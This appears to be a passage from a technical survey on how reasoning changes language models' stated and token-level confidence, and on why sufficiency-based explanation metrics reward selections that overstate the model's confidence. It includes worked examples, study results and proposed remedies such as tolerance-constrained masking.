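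An increase alone therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, so Welch and colleagues ask whether it depends on correctness. Implicit answer conditioning predicts about the same average shift for right and wrong answers:

E[Δs | ŷ is right] ≈ E[Δs | ŷ is wrong]

They tested this with Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. They cut off each chain of thought at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each one. On average, this probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

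If every answer gained 20 points of confidence, the average gains for right and wrong answers would be equal, and the ranking of answers by confidence would stay the same. The ranking changes when the gains vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, as in this invented example.

| Answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| Right | 60% | 95% | +35 |
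| Wrong | 50% | 85% | +35 |
| Wrong | 40% | 45% | +5 |

Reasoning raises confidence by an average of 20 points for both the right and the wrong answers. Both right answers rank above both wrong ones without reasoning, but with it, a wrong answer at 85% confidence outranks a right one at 75%.

### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues measure the ranking with the *prediction rejection ratio*. If a system's confidence is informative, withholding its least confident answers first quickly lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. The ratio compares this improvement with what a perfect ranking would achieve, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

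If mentions of the answer cause the problem, hiding them should improve the ratio. The researchers took 3,900 items whose reasoning contained the final answer from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge about a picture. They masked every exact mention of the answer in the reasoning, left the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They repeated the experiment on MathVista.

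| Reasoning visible to the model | Rejection ratio, OK-VQA | Rejection ratio, MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| All | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| All except mentions of the answer | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| All except random tokens | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the mentions of the answer undid nearly all of the damage, while random masking undid little. The answers were identical in the three conditions with reasoning, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that seeing its own answer in the text distorts the model's confidence. However, the ratio depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't show how much confidence the mentions added.

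The MathVista result is weaker. Hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking disrupts the mathematical working. Reasoning can also imply an answer without containing it. For example, a chain that ends with "12 minus 5" makes "7" very predictable.

Repetition had a similar effect. The more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the higher the probability the model gave that answer, even among wrong answers. In an extreme version with 200 MathVista questions, the researchers asked the model to reason and answer again with its earlier attempts still in view. After a single round, the model gave its answer a probability close to 100%, without a matching gain in accuracy.

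After controlling for correctness, the researchers found that longer chains went with lower confidence, and they concluded that length does not cause the inflation. But this compares different questions, and hard questions may lead to both long reasoning and low confidence. It doesn't show how reasoning for longer about the same question would affect a model's confidence.

### Self-reports and agreement between answers

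Researchers can also measure confidence by asking the model or by sampling several answers. For a self-report, Welch and colleagues asked the model whether it was confident in its answer and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For agreement, they sampled ten answers and took the share that matched the most common one. In the earlier example of six chains for "A" and four for "B", agreement is 60%, even though the model is certain of its answer after each chain.

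The table gives rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL. Each cell lists the ratios for the ordinary model without reasoning, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
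| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

Answer probabilities always ranked answers less well with reasoning. Agreement ranked them better on every dataset except pet breeds, where reasoning also slightly reduced accuracy. Its main drawback is that it requires several complete chains for each question. It also can't detect a mistake that every chain repeats.

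Self-reports did not rise systematically with reasoning, perhaps because the prompts gave the model the question, the picture and its answer but not the reasoning behind it. The model could still reason afresh about whether to say "yes". Even so, the self-reports were not reliable. Those from the version trained to reason ranked answers less well on all four datasets than the ordinary model's did without reasoning.

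The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Across four models and four datasets, reasoning reduced this error in all 16 cases when confidence was measured by agreement, but increased it in 13 when confidence was measured by answer probability.

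### Stated confidence when models reason for longer

Most users of commercial models can't see token probabilities, so they depend on the confidence stated in the answers. Several studies have varied how long a model reasons and recorded the confidence stated afterward.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the label. The researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the models' average with the scientists'. They measured Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence at 6% with no thinking budget and 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, about possible causes of cancer, overconfidence rose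 from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

Accuracy did not consistently rise with confidence. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

These figures do not measure the model's confidence in its own answers, because a model can label a claim "very high" and be unsure of the label. The result shows that some extra reasoning made Gemini overrate the strength of scientific evidence, which is a related failing but not an overshoot. Searching the web helped far more than thinking did, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Some of that gain may have come from finding the IPCC reports, where the label follows the statement.

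Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to state their confidence in their answers at low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On questions that the models got wrong at every level, more reasoning raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because every answer in this group is wrong, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in their mistakes.

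This selection excludes every question that extra reasoning helped a model get right. Across all questions, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average. The benefit was clearest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy barely improved and calibration got worse. The main results also don't include a separate figure for questions that the models always got right, so we can't use them to compare the two shifts as Welch and colleagues do.

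Mei and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to revise the stated confidence. Instructions to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident, and the share of Claude's estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A neutral request that did not mention flaws made calibration slightly worse on average.

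More reasoning does not always increase overconfidence. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Each model had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. Only 9% to 44% of the ranges did, depending on the model and the effort setting, which is severe overconfidence. Across all models combined, this share didn't change significantly between low, medium and high effort. The ranges became somewhat wider relative to the estimates as effort increased. Some models left many more questions unanswered at low effort, so the effort settings were not compared on exactly the same questions.

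### Does the first guess settle the answer?

One theory holds that a model commits to an answer early and then argues for it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this idea into a simple model with three steps:

1. The language model picks an initial hypothesis.
2. It writes reasoning that depends on this hypothesis, so supporting text becomes increasingly likely.
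3. It states a confidence that increases with how consistent the reasoning is.

If the hypothesis never changes, more reasoning can't affect accuracy but keeps raising confidence, so the gap between them widens.

Their own data mostly contradict this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions with four different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the results in percent and percentage points. The confidence column is the sum of their figures for accuracy and for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

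| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 95.4 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Light | 73.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 65.3 | 98.9 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| Heavy | 73.9 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 28 points and the gap halved. The language model was already 95% confident without reasoning, so its confidence had little room to rise as predicted. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the theory, because accuracy fell there while confidence rose slightly. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their first hypothesis and that this helps explain the gains in accuracy.

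They base their main conclusion on the calibration errors, which are highest with light reasoning. But those figures can't be right if they come from the same answers as the rest of the table. Calibration error averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With heavy reasoning, the overall gap is 24.5 points, so the calibration error can't be 1.5. The sample is also weak because only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence.

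A partial version of the theory remains plausible. The masking experiment found that text that already favours an answer makes that answer more probable. But the early text doesn't necessarily determine the final answer, because a model may later write something that counts against its first idea.

### Reasoning that makes confidence more accurate

Yoon and colleagues argue that this kind of revision explains why the reasoning models they tested were better calibrated than ordinary ones. They call exploring alternatives, checking an answer and going back to correct a mistake *slow thinking*. Calibration got significantly worse when they removed such passages from the chain of thought. Ordinary models became better calibrated after seeing examples of slow thinking in the prompt. Explicitly asking a model to reason about its confidence helped much less.

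On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart even though it got fewer answers right (57% against 64%), so better calibration was not just a result of higher accuracy. Its calibration error was 20.9 points against 24.6, and its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary models tended to use very few confidence levels. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions in either the 85% or the 95% band.

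CALIBER, the training method from Finlay and colleagues, teaches a model to use information from its own reasoning when estimating its confidence. The model gives one estimate before reasoning and another after answering, and each has its own target. During training, the model attempts every question 32 times, and the target for the first estimate is the share of attempts that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if the particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each estimate falls with the square of its distance from the target, so an overestimate lowers the reward as much as an underestimate of the same size.

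The table shows the average change from the first estimate to the second, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 7B model, right answers | 7B model, wrong answers | 30B model, right answers | 30B model, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.0 | −8.1 | −6.8 | −26.6 |
| GPQA | −6.2 | −10.2 | −24.2 | −38.4 |
| SimpleQA | +4.0 | −3.3 | −34.4 | −43.4 |

In every row, the change in confidence is more favourable for right answers than for wrong ones, as it was for the trivia questions described earlier. By contrast, Welch and colleagues found that answer probabilities shifted equally for both. The 30-billion-parameter model's large falls in confidence also correct poor initial estimates. On GPQA, its first estimate averaged 89% for both right and wrong answers, although it answered only 58% of the questions correctly.

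One wrong answer shows how reasoning can lower confidence. The question said that 196 people had caught flu after two rounds of infection, and asked how many people each patient infected per round. The right answer is 13. The 7-billion-parameter model set up the wrong equation and found that it had no whole-number solution. It tried 13 and 14, saw that neither fitted, and answered 14 anyway. Its confidence fell from 80% to 30%, as the second estimate reflected the failed check in the reasoning.

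Training for correctness alone did not produce this behaviour. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way had a calibration error of 21.1 points, compared with 2.8 for CALIBER. Its stated confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than CALIBER's, at 78.9% against 78.0%.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. This worsened calibration for both model sizes on the three datasets that differed from the training data. On GPQA, for example, the larger model's calibration error was 14.3 points with swapped targets and 2.5 with the proper ones. On mathematics, the swap made hardly any difference to the smaller model. Matching each estimate to what the model knows at that point seems to matter most on unfamiliar types of questions.

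### Measure, task and training

These studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. A token probability taken after the reasoning measures how well an answer follows from one chain of thought. Agreement measures how often different chains reach the same answer. A stated confidence can reflect doubts in the reasoning, but only if the model has learned to use them.

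The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on the task. In Welch and colleagues' results for self-reported confidence, reasoning reduced the calibration error for all four models on MathVista and MMMU-Pro, where it usually improved accuracy. It increased the error for all four on OK-VQA, where it made every model less accurate. Mei and colleagues likewise found that calibration improved when extra reasoning produced more right answers. If a model doesn't know an obscure fact, more thinking may only supply reasons for a guess. But the task doesn't explain everything, since Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions even when reasoning did not improve accuracy.

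Training may account for some of the remaining differences. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer questions about a video when the video doesn't contain the answer. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at this by 4 to 13 points, depending on the dataset. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration score. The paper attributes such differences to how developers trained the reasoning. But it compares only three pairs of model variants, and the variants differ in more than their training.

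### Recent frontier models

Stated confidence can still be a poor guide to accuracy in models from 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) in one test condition came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share falls to about half under a revised scoring.

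In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to each author's age and gender. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. The study used only three texts, chosen to go against stereotypes, so we can't infer from these figures how the models do on ordinary questions.

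Neither study compares confidence before and after reasoning. No published study seems to test whether the strongest current models gain as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones.

### Telling an earned rise from an overshoot

Suppose a model answers a set of questions without reasoning, then reasons about them and reassesses its confidence in those original answers. If the model is calibrated before it reasons, its average confidence equals the proportion of those answers that are right. Reasoning can't change which of them are right, so if the model is still calibrated afterwards, its average confidence in them must be the same as before.

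Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and 60 are right. Good reasoning might raise its average confidence to 80% in the right answers and lower it to 30% in the wrong ones. The overall average would still be 60%, but the model could separate right answers from wrong ones much better. If reasoning instead raises its confidence to 85% in all 100 answers, the model is overconfident by 25 points, because still only 60 are right.

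An increase in average confidence is justified if the model was underconfident to begin with, or if it can change its answers and more of them become right. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, average confidence should rise to 75% too. If confidence reaches 90% instead, 15 points of the increase are unjustified.

A model can still be overconfident when reasoning raises its confidence more in right answers than in wrong ones. In the first example, reasoning might raise confidence to 95% in the 60 right answers and to 80% in the 40 wrong ones. The two groups are easier to tell apart, but average confidence is 89% and accuracy is still 60%. A good test therefore reports the shifts for right and wrong answers separately and compares confidence after reasoning with accuracy. It must also measure confidence the same way before and after reasoning, because a token probability and a self-report are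 not comparable.

This test requires questions with known answers, so it can't determine whether the answer to a new question is right. For a new question, the easiest check is to run the model several times and see how often it reaches the same answer. If the model is 99% confident in its answer after one chain of thought, but only six chains in ten reach that answer, the 99% mostly reflects commitment to that chain, and a person who reads only that chain may be persuaded along with the model. If all ten reach the same answer, they may still share a mistake, and more samples from the same model won't reveal it.

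## Why objectives that reward sufficiency produce overshoot

Highlights, heatmaps, circuits and citations are all parts selected from something larger. Researchers often score the selected part by how strongly it supports the answer, with no upper limit. This scoring tends to produce overshoot even when the model behaves sensibly and the explanation contains only true evidence.

### The full input is also a candidate

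Let E(S) be the model's confidence in its answer when it has only S, a subset of the input. If the explainer (the method or person choosing the explanation) may pick any subset, it may also pick the whole input, for which the confidence is F. The best subset must therefore score at least as high:

max E(S) ≥ E(whole input) = F

The best possible sufficiency score, F − E, is therefore never above zero. If any fragment gives more confidence than the whole input, the best-scoring explanation overshoots. This holds for any model, whether the fragment raises confidence because it leaves out counter-evidence or because the model handles it badly.

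Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that there is likewise always a selection that preserves the model's answer when the rest of the input is deleted. The whole input is one, since nothing is left to delete. They warn that such a selection can be vacuous, meaning it provides no information about the classifier.

A size limit removes the whole input from the candidates, so the best selection may now give less confidence than F. It may also still overshoot, as in the flu example:

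| Number of findings | Selection with the highest confidence | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fever | 1.6 | 83% |
| 2 | Fever, aches | 2.5 | 92% |
| 3 | Fever, aches, relative with flu | 2.9 | 95% |
| Exactly 4 | The same three and gradual onset | 2.0 | 88% |
| All 5 | Everything | 0.8 | 69% |

A limit is more likely to cause a shortfall when many small items support the answer. If ten findings each add 0.3 to the log-odds, the full input gives 95% confidence, but any five of them give only 82%.

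Hase and colleagues limited their search to keeping at most half of the tokens, so the arithmetic did not guarantee scores of zero or below. Their overshoots depended on the models and texts.

A search can also produce an overshoot just by selecting from random variation in the model's confidence. Suppose that deleting words shifts the model's log-odds at random, up as often as down, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average shift would be zero, but the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 fragments would raise the log-odds by about 1.6. That would raise confidence from 69% to 92%, even if the fragment omitted no counter-evidence. Real fragments overlap, so their shifts aren't independent and the gain would probably be smaller.

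Some recent definitions of sufficiency still set no upper limit. *Hakken* (2026), which predicts scientific discoveries, supports each prediction with a few facts from a database. It describes sufficiency as how well those facts alone reproduce the model's score. But its formula subtracts the original score from the score with the facts alone, so an exact match gives zero and an overshoot gives a positive value.

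### Which items the best subset leaves out

If evidence adds up in log-odds, we can work out exactly which items a confidence-maximising explainer will omit. Let b be the answer's log-odds before any evidence, and let each item have a weight that is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it opposes it.

- Log-odds with the full input = b + the sum of all the weights
- Log-odds with the explanation = b + the sum of the selected weights
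- Overshoot in log-odds = −(the sum of the omitted weights)

In the flu example, the omitted weights are −1.2 and −0.9, so the overshoot is 2.1.

The overshoot is largest when the explainer keeps every item with a positive weight and omits every item with a negative one. The same selection maximises the probability, which always rises with the log-odds. If the explainer may keep only a few items, it keeps those with the largest positive weights and still omits all the contrary evidence. The explanation then overshoots whenever the omitted contrary evidence outweighs the omitted favourable evidence.

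Penalizing length doesn't help. If the objective subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds for each item kept, the explainer keeps an item only if its weight exceeds that amount, which a negative weight never does. An irrelevant finding, with a weight of zero, even scores higher than a negative test. If the explanation must contain exactly four findings and the patient's eye colour is available, the explainer will add eye colour before gradual onset.

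This calculation fails when items interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an imaginary loan applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect without the other. Omitting either or both lowers the log-odds by 4, so we can't assign each a separate weight and add them up. The argument that the full input is also a candidate still holds.

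### What a reader can infer from selected evidence

Part of the evidence can reasonably make a reader more confident than all of it would. If someone chooses which items to show before knowing what they contain, the overshoots and shortfalls in confidence balance out.

Let v be the contents of the visible items. A consistent reader, whose probabilities all follow from one set of assumptions, gives "flu" a probability of P(flu | v). Full-context confidence also depends on the rest of the evidence. Averaging over everything the rest might contain gives

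Σ P(rest | v) × P(flu | v, rest) = P(flu | v)

Average full-context confidence in "flu" therefore equals explanation-only confidence.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which start out equally likely. Five independent signals each point to the right answer 70% of the time. The explainer always shows the first signal, which in this case points to yes. The reader's confidence in yes is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. Each further yes signal multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, and each no signal divides them by 7/3.

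| Number of the other four signals pointing to yes | How often this happens | Full-context confidence in yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 | 18% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 70% |
| 3 | 31% | 93% |
| 4 | 17% | 99% |

Weighted by how often each row occurs, the confidences in the last column average 70%.

Now suppose the explainer looks at all five signals and shows one that points to yes whenever there is one, choosing at random if there are several. A naive reader treats it like a signal chosen in advance and is again 70% confident. A reader who knows the rule works out how likely the explainer was to have a yes signal to show:

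- If the right answer is yes, the explainer has one unless all five signals are wrong. The probability is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.
- If the right answer is no, the explainer has one unless all five signals are right. The probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%.

The answers started out equally likely, so the probability of yes is 0.998/(0.998 + 0.832), or about 55%. The explainer would probably have found a yes signal in either case, so seeing one is weak evidence.

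According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, a reader can safely ignore how someone chose the evidence if every situation that fits what the reader saw was equally likely to lead to that message. That condition fails here, because the explainer is certain to show the second signal if it is the only one pointing to yes, but has only a one in five chance of showing it if all five do. The naive reader ignores this difference in arriving at 70%. The condition would hold if the explainer chose which signal to reveal independently of what the signals contain.

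Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three because the host's choice depended on where the car was, though the two closed doors can seem equally likely to hide it.

A reader who knows the explainer's rule cannot be misled on average. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) uses the term *Bayes-plausible* for beliefs that average to the starting probability. In the example, the explainer shows a yes signal 91.5% of the time, which raises the informed reader's confidence in yes to 54.5%. The other 8.5% of the time, the explainer has no yes signal to show, and the informed reader's confidence drops to 1.4%. The weighted average is 50%, the starting probability. A naive reader who stays at 50% when the explainer shows nothing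 has an average confidence in yes of 68%.

### Explanations for the model's own answer

The explainer in that example argues for yes regardless of the model's answer. Explanations usually support the model's answer, and this changes the result. If the model gives the answer that most of the five signals support, it is right 84% of the time, and its average full-context confidence is also 84%.

If the explainer shows one supporting signal, the naive reader's 70% is now too low on average. But if it shows every supporting signal and hides the rest, the naive reader becomes overconfident:

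| Supporting signals shown | How often this happens | Naive reader's confidence | Full-context confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 93% | 70% |
| 4 | 39% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 17% | 99% | 99% |

The naive reader's average confidence is 95%, 11 points too high. A reader who knows the rule and the total number of signals can infer that the hidden signals point the other way and so recover the model's confidence exactly.

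Suppose instead that the explainer always shows the first signal, whether or not it supports the model's answer. That signal alone gives the answer an average probability of about 60%, which is 24 points lower than with the full evidence. We should expect this shortfall, because the model's answer is the one with the most support in the full evidence. If a part chosen without regard to its contents gives the answer a higher average probability than the full evidence does, the model must be responding inconsistently to partial evidence.

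### What the reader assumes about the rest

After seeing the same yes signal from the explainer that always argues for yes, the naive reader expects 58% of the four hidden signals to point to yes, while the informed reader expects 43%. Whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the same kind of assumption about what is hidden.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes the assumption explicit. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one picture "savannah", other pictures with zebras should get the same label. How often they do depends on the collection of pictures. The explanation might be sufficient for wildlife photographs but not for pictures of zoos.

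*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends this idea to explanations written in ordinary language. According to the paper's conference slides, its theorem is that an explanation that fits inputs with different outputs can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

The flu list shows why. In a clinic where every patient with the three listed findings also has two contrary ones, a negative test and a gradual onset, the model is 69% confident each time. Anyone who knows this can infer the model's confidence from the list. If only half of these patients had the contrary findings, the list would leave the model's confidence uncertain.

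For a written explanation, there is no obvious set of other inputs to consider. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the language model generate them. Their metric, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. Given the explanation, it generates alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. It answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new output probabilities with the original ones.

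This is a favourable test, because the model fills in the missing details according to its own beliefs. The explanations were still generally insufficient. Scores were only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy or the uncertainty of the output. (An earlier abstract, *Sufficiency is Relative*, called them uncorrelated.) Nguyen and colleagues could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token.

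SCSuff's results agreed with those of more targeted tests where both applied. In one such test, researchers add a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint in its explanation. SCSuff doesn't require researchers to guess which influence the explanation might omit.

These results show that written explanations often leave out information that affects the output, but not how often the omission makes the answer look better supported. An explanation may be insufficient because the alternative inputs raise confidence, lower it or change the answer.

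The assumption also matters when researchers delete or replace features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains and tests explanations under several ways of handling missing features, because the choice affects both the explanation and its score.

The strictest approach requires every input that contains the explanation to get the same answer. Even the whole input can fail this requirement. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that the negative review "not great" contains the positive review "great". They found such conflicts in nine of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and written opinions. In MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are part of another molecule with the opposite label. If a classifier reproduces the labels in a dataset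 with such conflicts, no explainer that selects parts of the input can meet the requirement for every input.

### The claim that each measure tests

A list of important features is not a specific claim about the model, so each measure of faithfulness has to define the claim it tests. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight measures in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response, and how to combine the results. The table shows five of these measures.

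| Measure | Claim about the explanation | Result that scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Its importance values predict how the model's score will change | Exactly the predicted change |
| Comprehensiveness | The model's answer depends on the selected words | The largest fall after deleting them |
| Sufficiency | The selected words are enough to support the answer | The highest confidence |
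| Insertion | Restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the answer | The highest confidence at each step |
| PGU | The features outside the selection don't matter | No change when those features change |

Sufficiency and insertion favour overshoot because they measure only how well the selected features support the prediction. In the flu example, the list of favourable findings would score worse on PGU for omitting the negative test, because altering that test result would change the model's confidence.

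Shanklin and colleagues also construct an example in which three explanations of the same output each score best on a different measure. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its two top-ranked features alone preserve only 1 point of the model's original score of 20, while the top two features from the best of the three explanations on this test preserve 7. They conclude that the purpose of an explanation should determine which claim to test.

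A test of whether the answer stays the same can miss an overshoot. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines the reasons that eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families give for their decisions. Its scores record whether the output changes, but not by how much. Stronger changes to the input produced higher necessity scores, so the paper advises interpreting each score in relation to the change tested.

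### Why chains of thought are different

When a model writes a chain of thought, the question remains in its context, so nothing has to be omitted. If nothing is omitted, the sum of omitted weights is zero, and the earlier formula can't explain a rise in confidence. The experiment that masked answers in the reasoning suggests that the rise comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with the text it has generated.

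In principle, a model's explanation provides no new evidence, because the model produces it from the question, its existing knowledge and some random choices. A reader that had already worked out everything that follows from the question would have no reason to change its confidence. Real models have not done all that work in advance, so a useful calculation can justify a change. But a model that treats its own conclusion as further evidence counts the same evidence twice.

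Overshoot can happen even when no one selects chains for high confidence. Welch and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, grouping them by whether each version was right. Answer probabilities tended to rise even when reasoning had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If a system also generates several chains and keeps the most confident one, that selection can add to the effect.

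Measures for chains of thought can reward a rise in confidence by treating it as evidence that the chain was necessary. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures necessity by the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the chain, and a higher value counts as better. On a question with two options, a chain that raises confidence from 60% to 99% scores 0.46, while one that leaves it at 60% scores zero. This is a reasonable test of whether the chain influenced the answer, but as a training target it would favour a chain that reinforced a wrong first guess over one that left the model appropriately unsure.

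## Requiring the explanation to match the model's original confidence

If scores with no upper limit produce overshoot, the natural remedy is to score an explanation by how closely it reproduces the model's confidence when it has the full context. Some methods only stop rewarding overshoot, while others also penalize it.

### Four remedies on the flu example

The model in the flu example is 69% confident when it has all five findings. This table scores four possible explanations with the original sufficiency score and with each remedy. Lower scores are better, and all are in percentage points except KL divergence.

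| Findings shown | Confidence | Sufficiency score | Clipped at zero | Absolute gap | KL divergence | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, aches, relative with flu | 95% | −26 | 0 | 26 | 0.33 | No |
| Fever, relative with flu, negative test | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Aches | 71% | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Fever, negative test | 60% | +9 | 9 | 9 | 0.018 | No |

All four remedies remove the reward for overshooting, so the list of favourable findings no longer scores higher than the exact match. The absolute gap and KL divergence also penalise every overshoot. A tolerance penalises only overshoots that exceed it, and clipping penalises none.

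Clipping replaces negative scores with zero, as in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* and later in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021). The favourable list and the exact match then tie, and any other part of the objective can break the tie. If shorter explanations count as better, fever alone scores better than the exact match, even though fever alone raises the model's confidence to 83%.

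The absolute gap, |F − E|, is lowest when the two confidences match exactly, and CMD applies the same idea to circuits. But the gap covers only the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose the model gives flu 69%, a cold 26% and pneumonia 5%, but from the explanation alone it gives flu 69%, a cold 5% and pneumonia 26%. The absolute gap is zero, but a doctor who saw only the explanation would worry about the wrong alternative. KL divergence compares all the probabilities and gives this explanation a score of 0.35, slightly worse than the score for the list of favourable findings.

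A remedy also has to cover the whole objective. In the citation example, penalising a positive hold corrected only part of the reward, because the drop term still favoured omitting the caveat.

### The smallest explanation within a tolerance

A fixed tolerance turns the choice of explanation into a constrained problem:

minimise |S| subject to |E(S) − F| ≤ ε

Here S is the set of items shown, |S| is its size, and ε is the tolerance. The whole input satisfies the constraint, so a solution always exists. With five findings, a computer can check all 32 possible selections, but a document of several hundred words has far too many to check.

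*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) poses the similar problem of finding the smallest set of input components that keeps the expected squared change in a classifier's score below a limit when random values replace the rest. Because the change is squared, a rise in the score counts as much as a fall of the same size. The paper also shows that one cannot systematically find a set much smaller than the full set of components, so practical methods give approximate solutions.

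De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, developed one such method, DiffMask, for language models. It hides as many tokens as possible while limiting the divergence D between the model's output on the full text, y, and its output on the masked text, ŷ:

minimise the number of tokens shown, subject to D(y‖ŷ) ≤ m for every text

They solve this by Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the objective:

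max over λ ≥ 0, min over masks: Σ [tokens shown + λ(D(y‖ŷ) − m)]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes divergence. While divergence is above the margin m, training raises λ, so matching the original output becomes more important than hiding tokens. Once divergence falls below m, training lowers λ and the method can hide more tokens.

A token is either shown or hidden, so training has no gradual change to follow. DiffMask therefore trains with random masks. Each token's mask has some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise varies smoothly up to one, so training can adjust the probabilities step by step. DiffMask replaces hidden tokens with a learned vector because a vector of zeros might mean something to the model.

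Finding the best mask under this constraint is difficult. De Cao and colleagues compared a version of this method with exhaustive search on a small sentiment classifier. The method found the best possible mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for an older way of training random choices.

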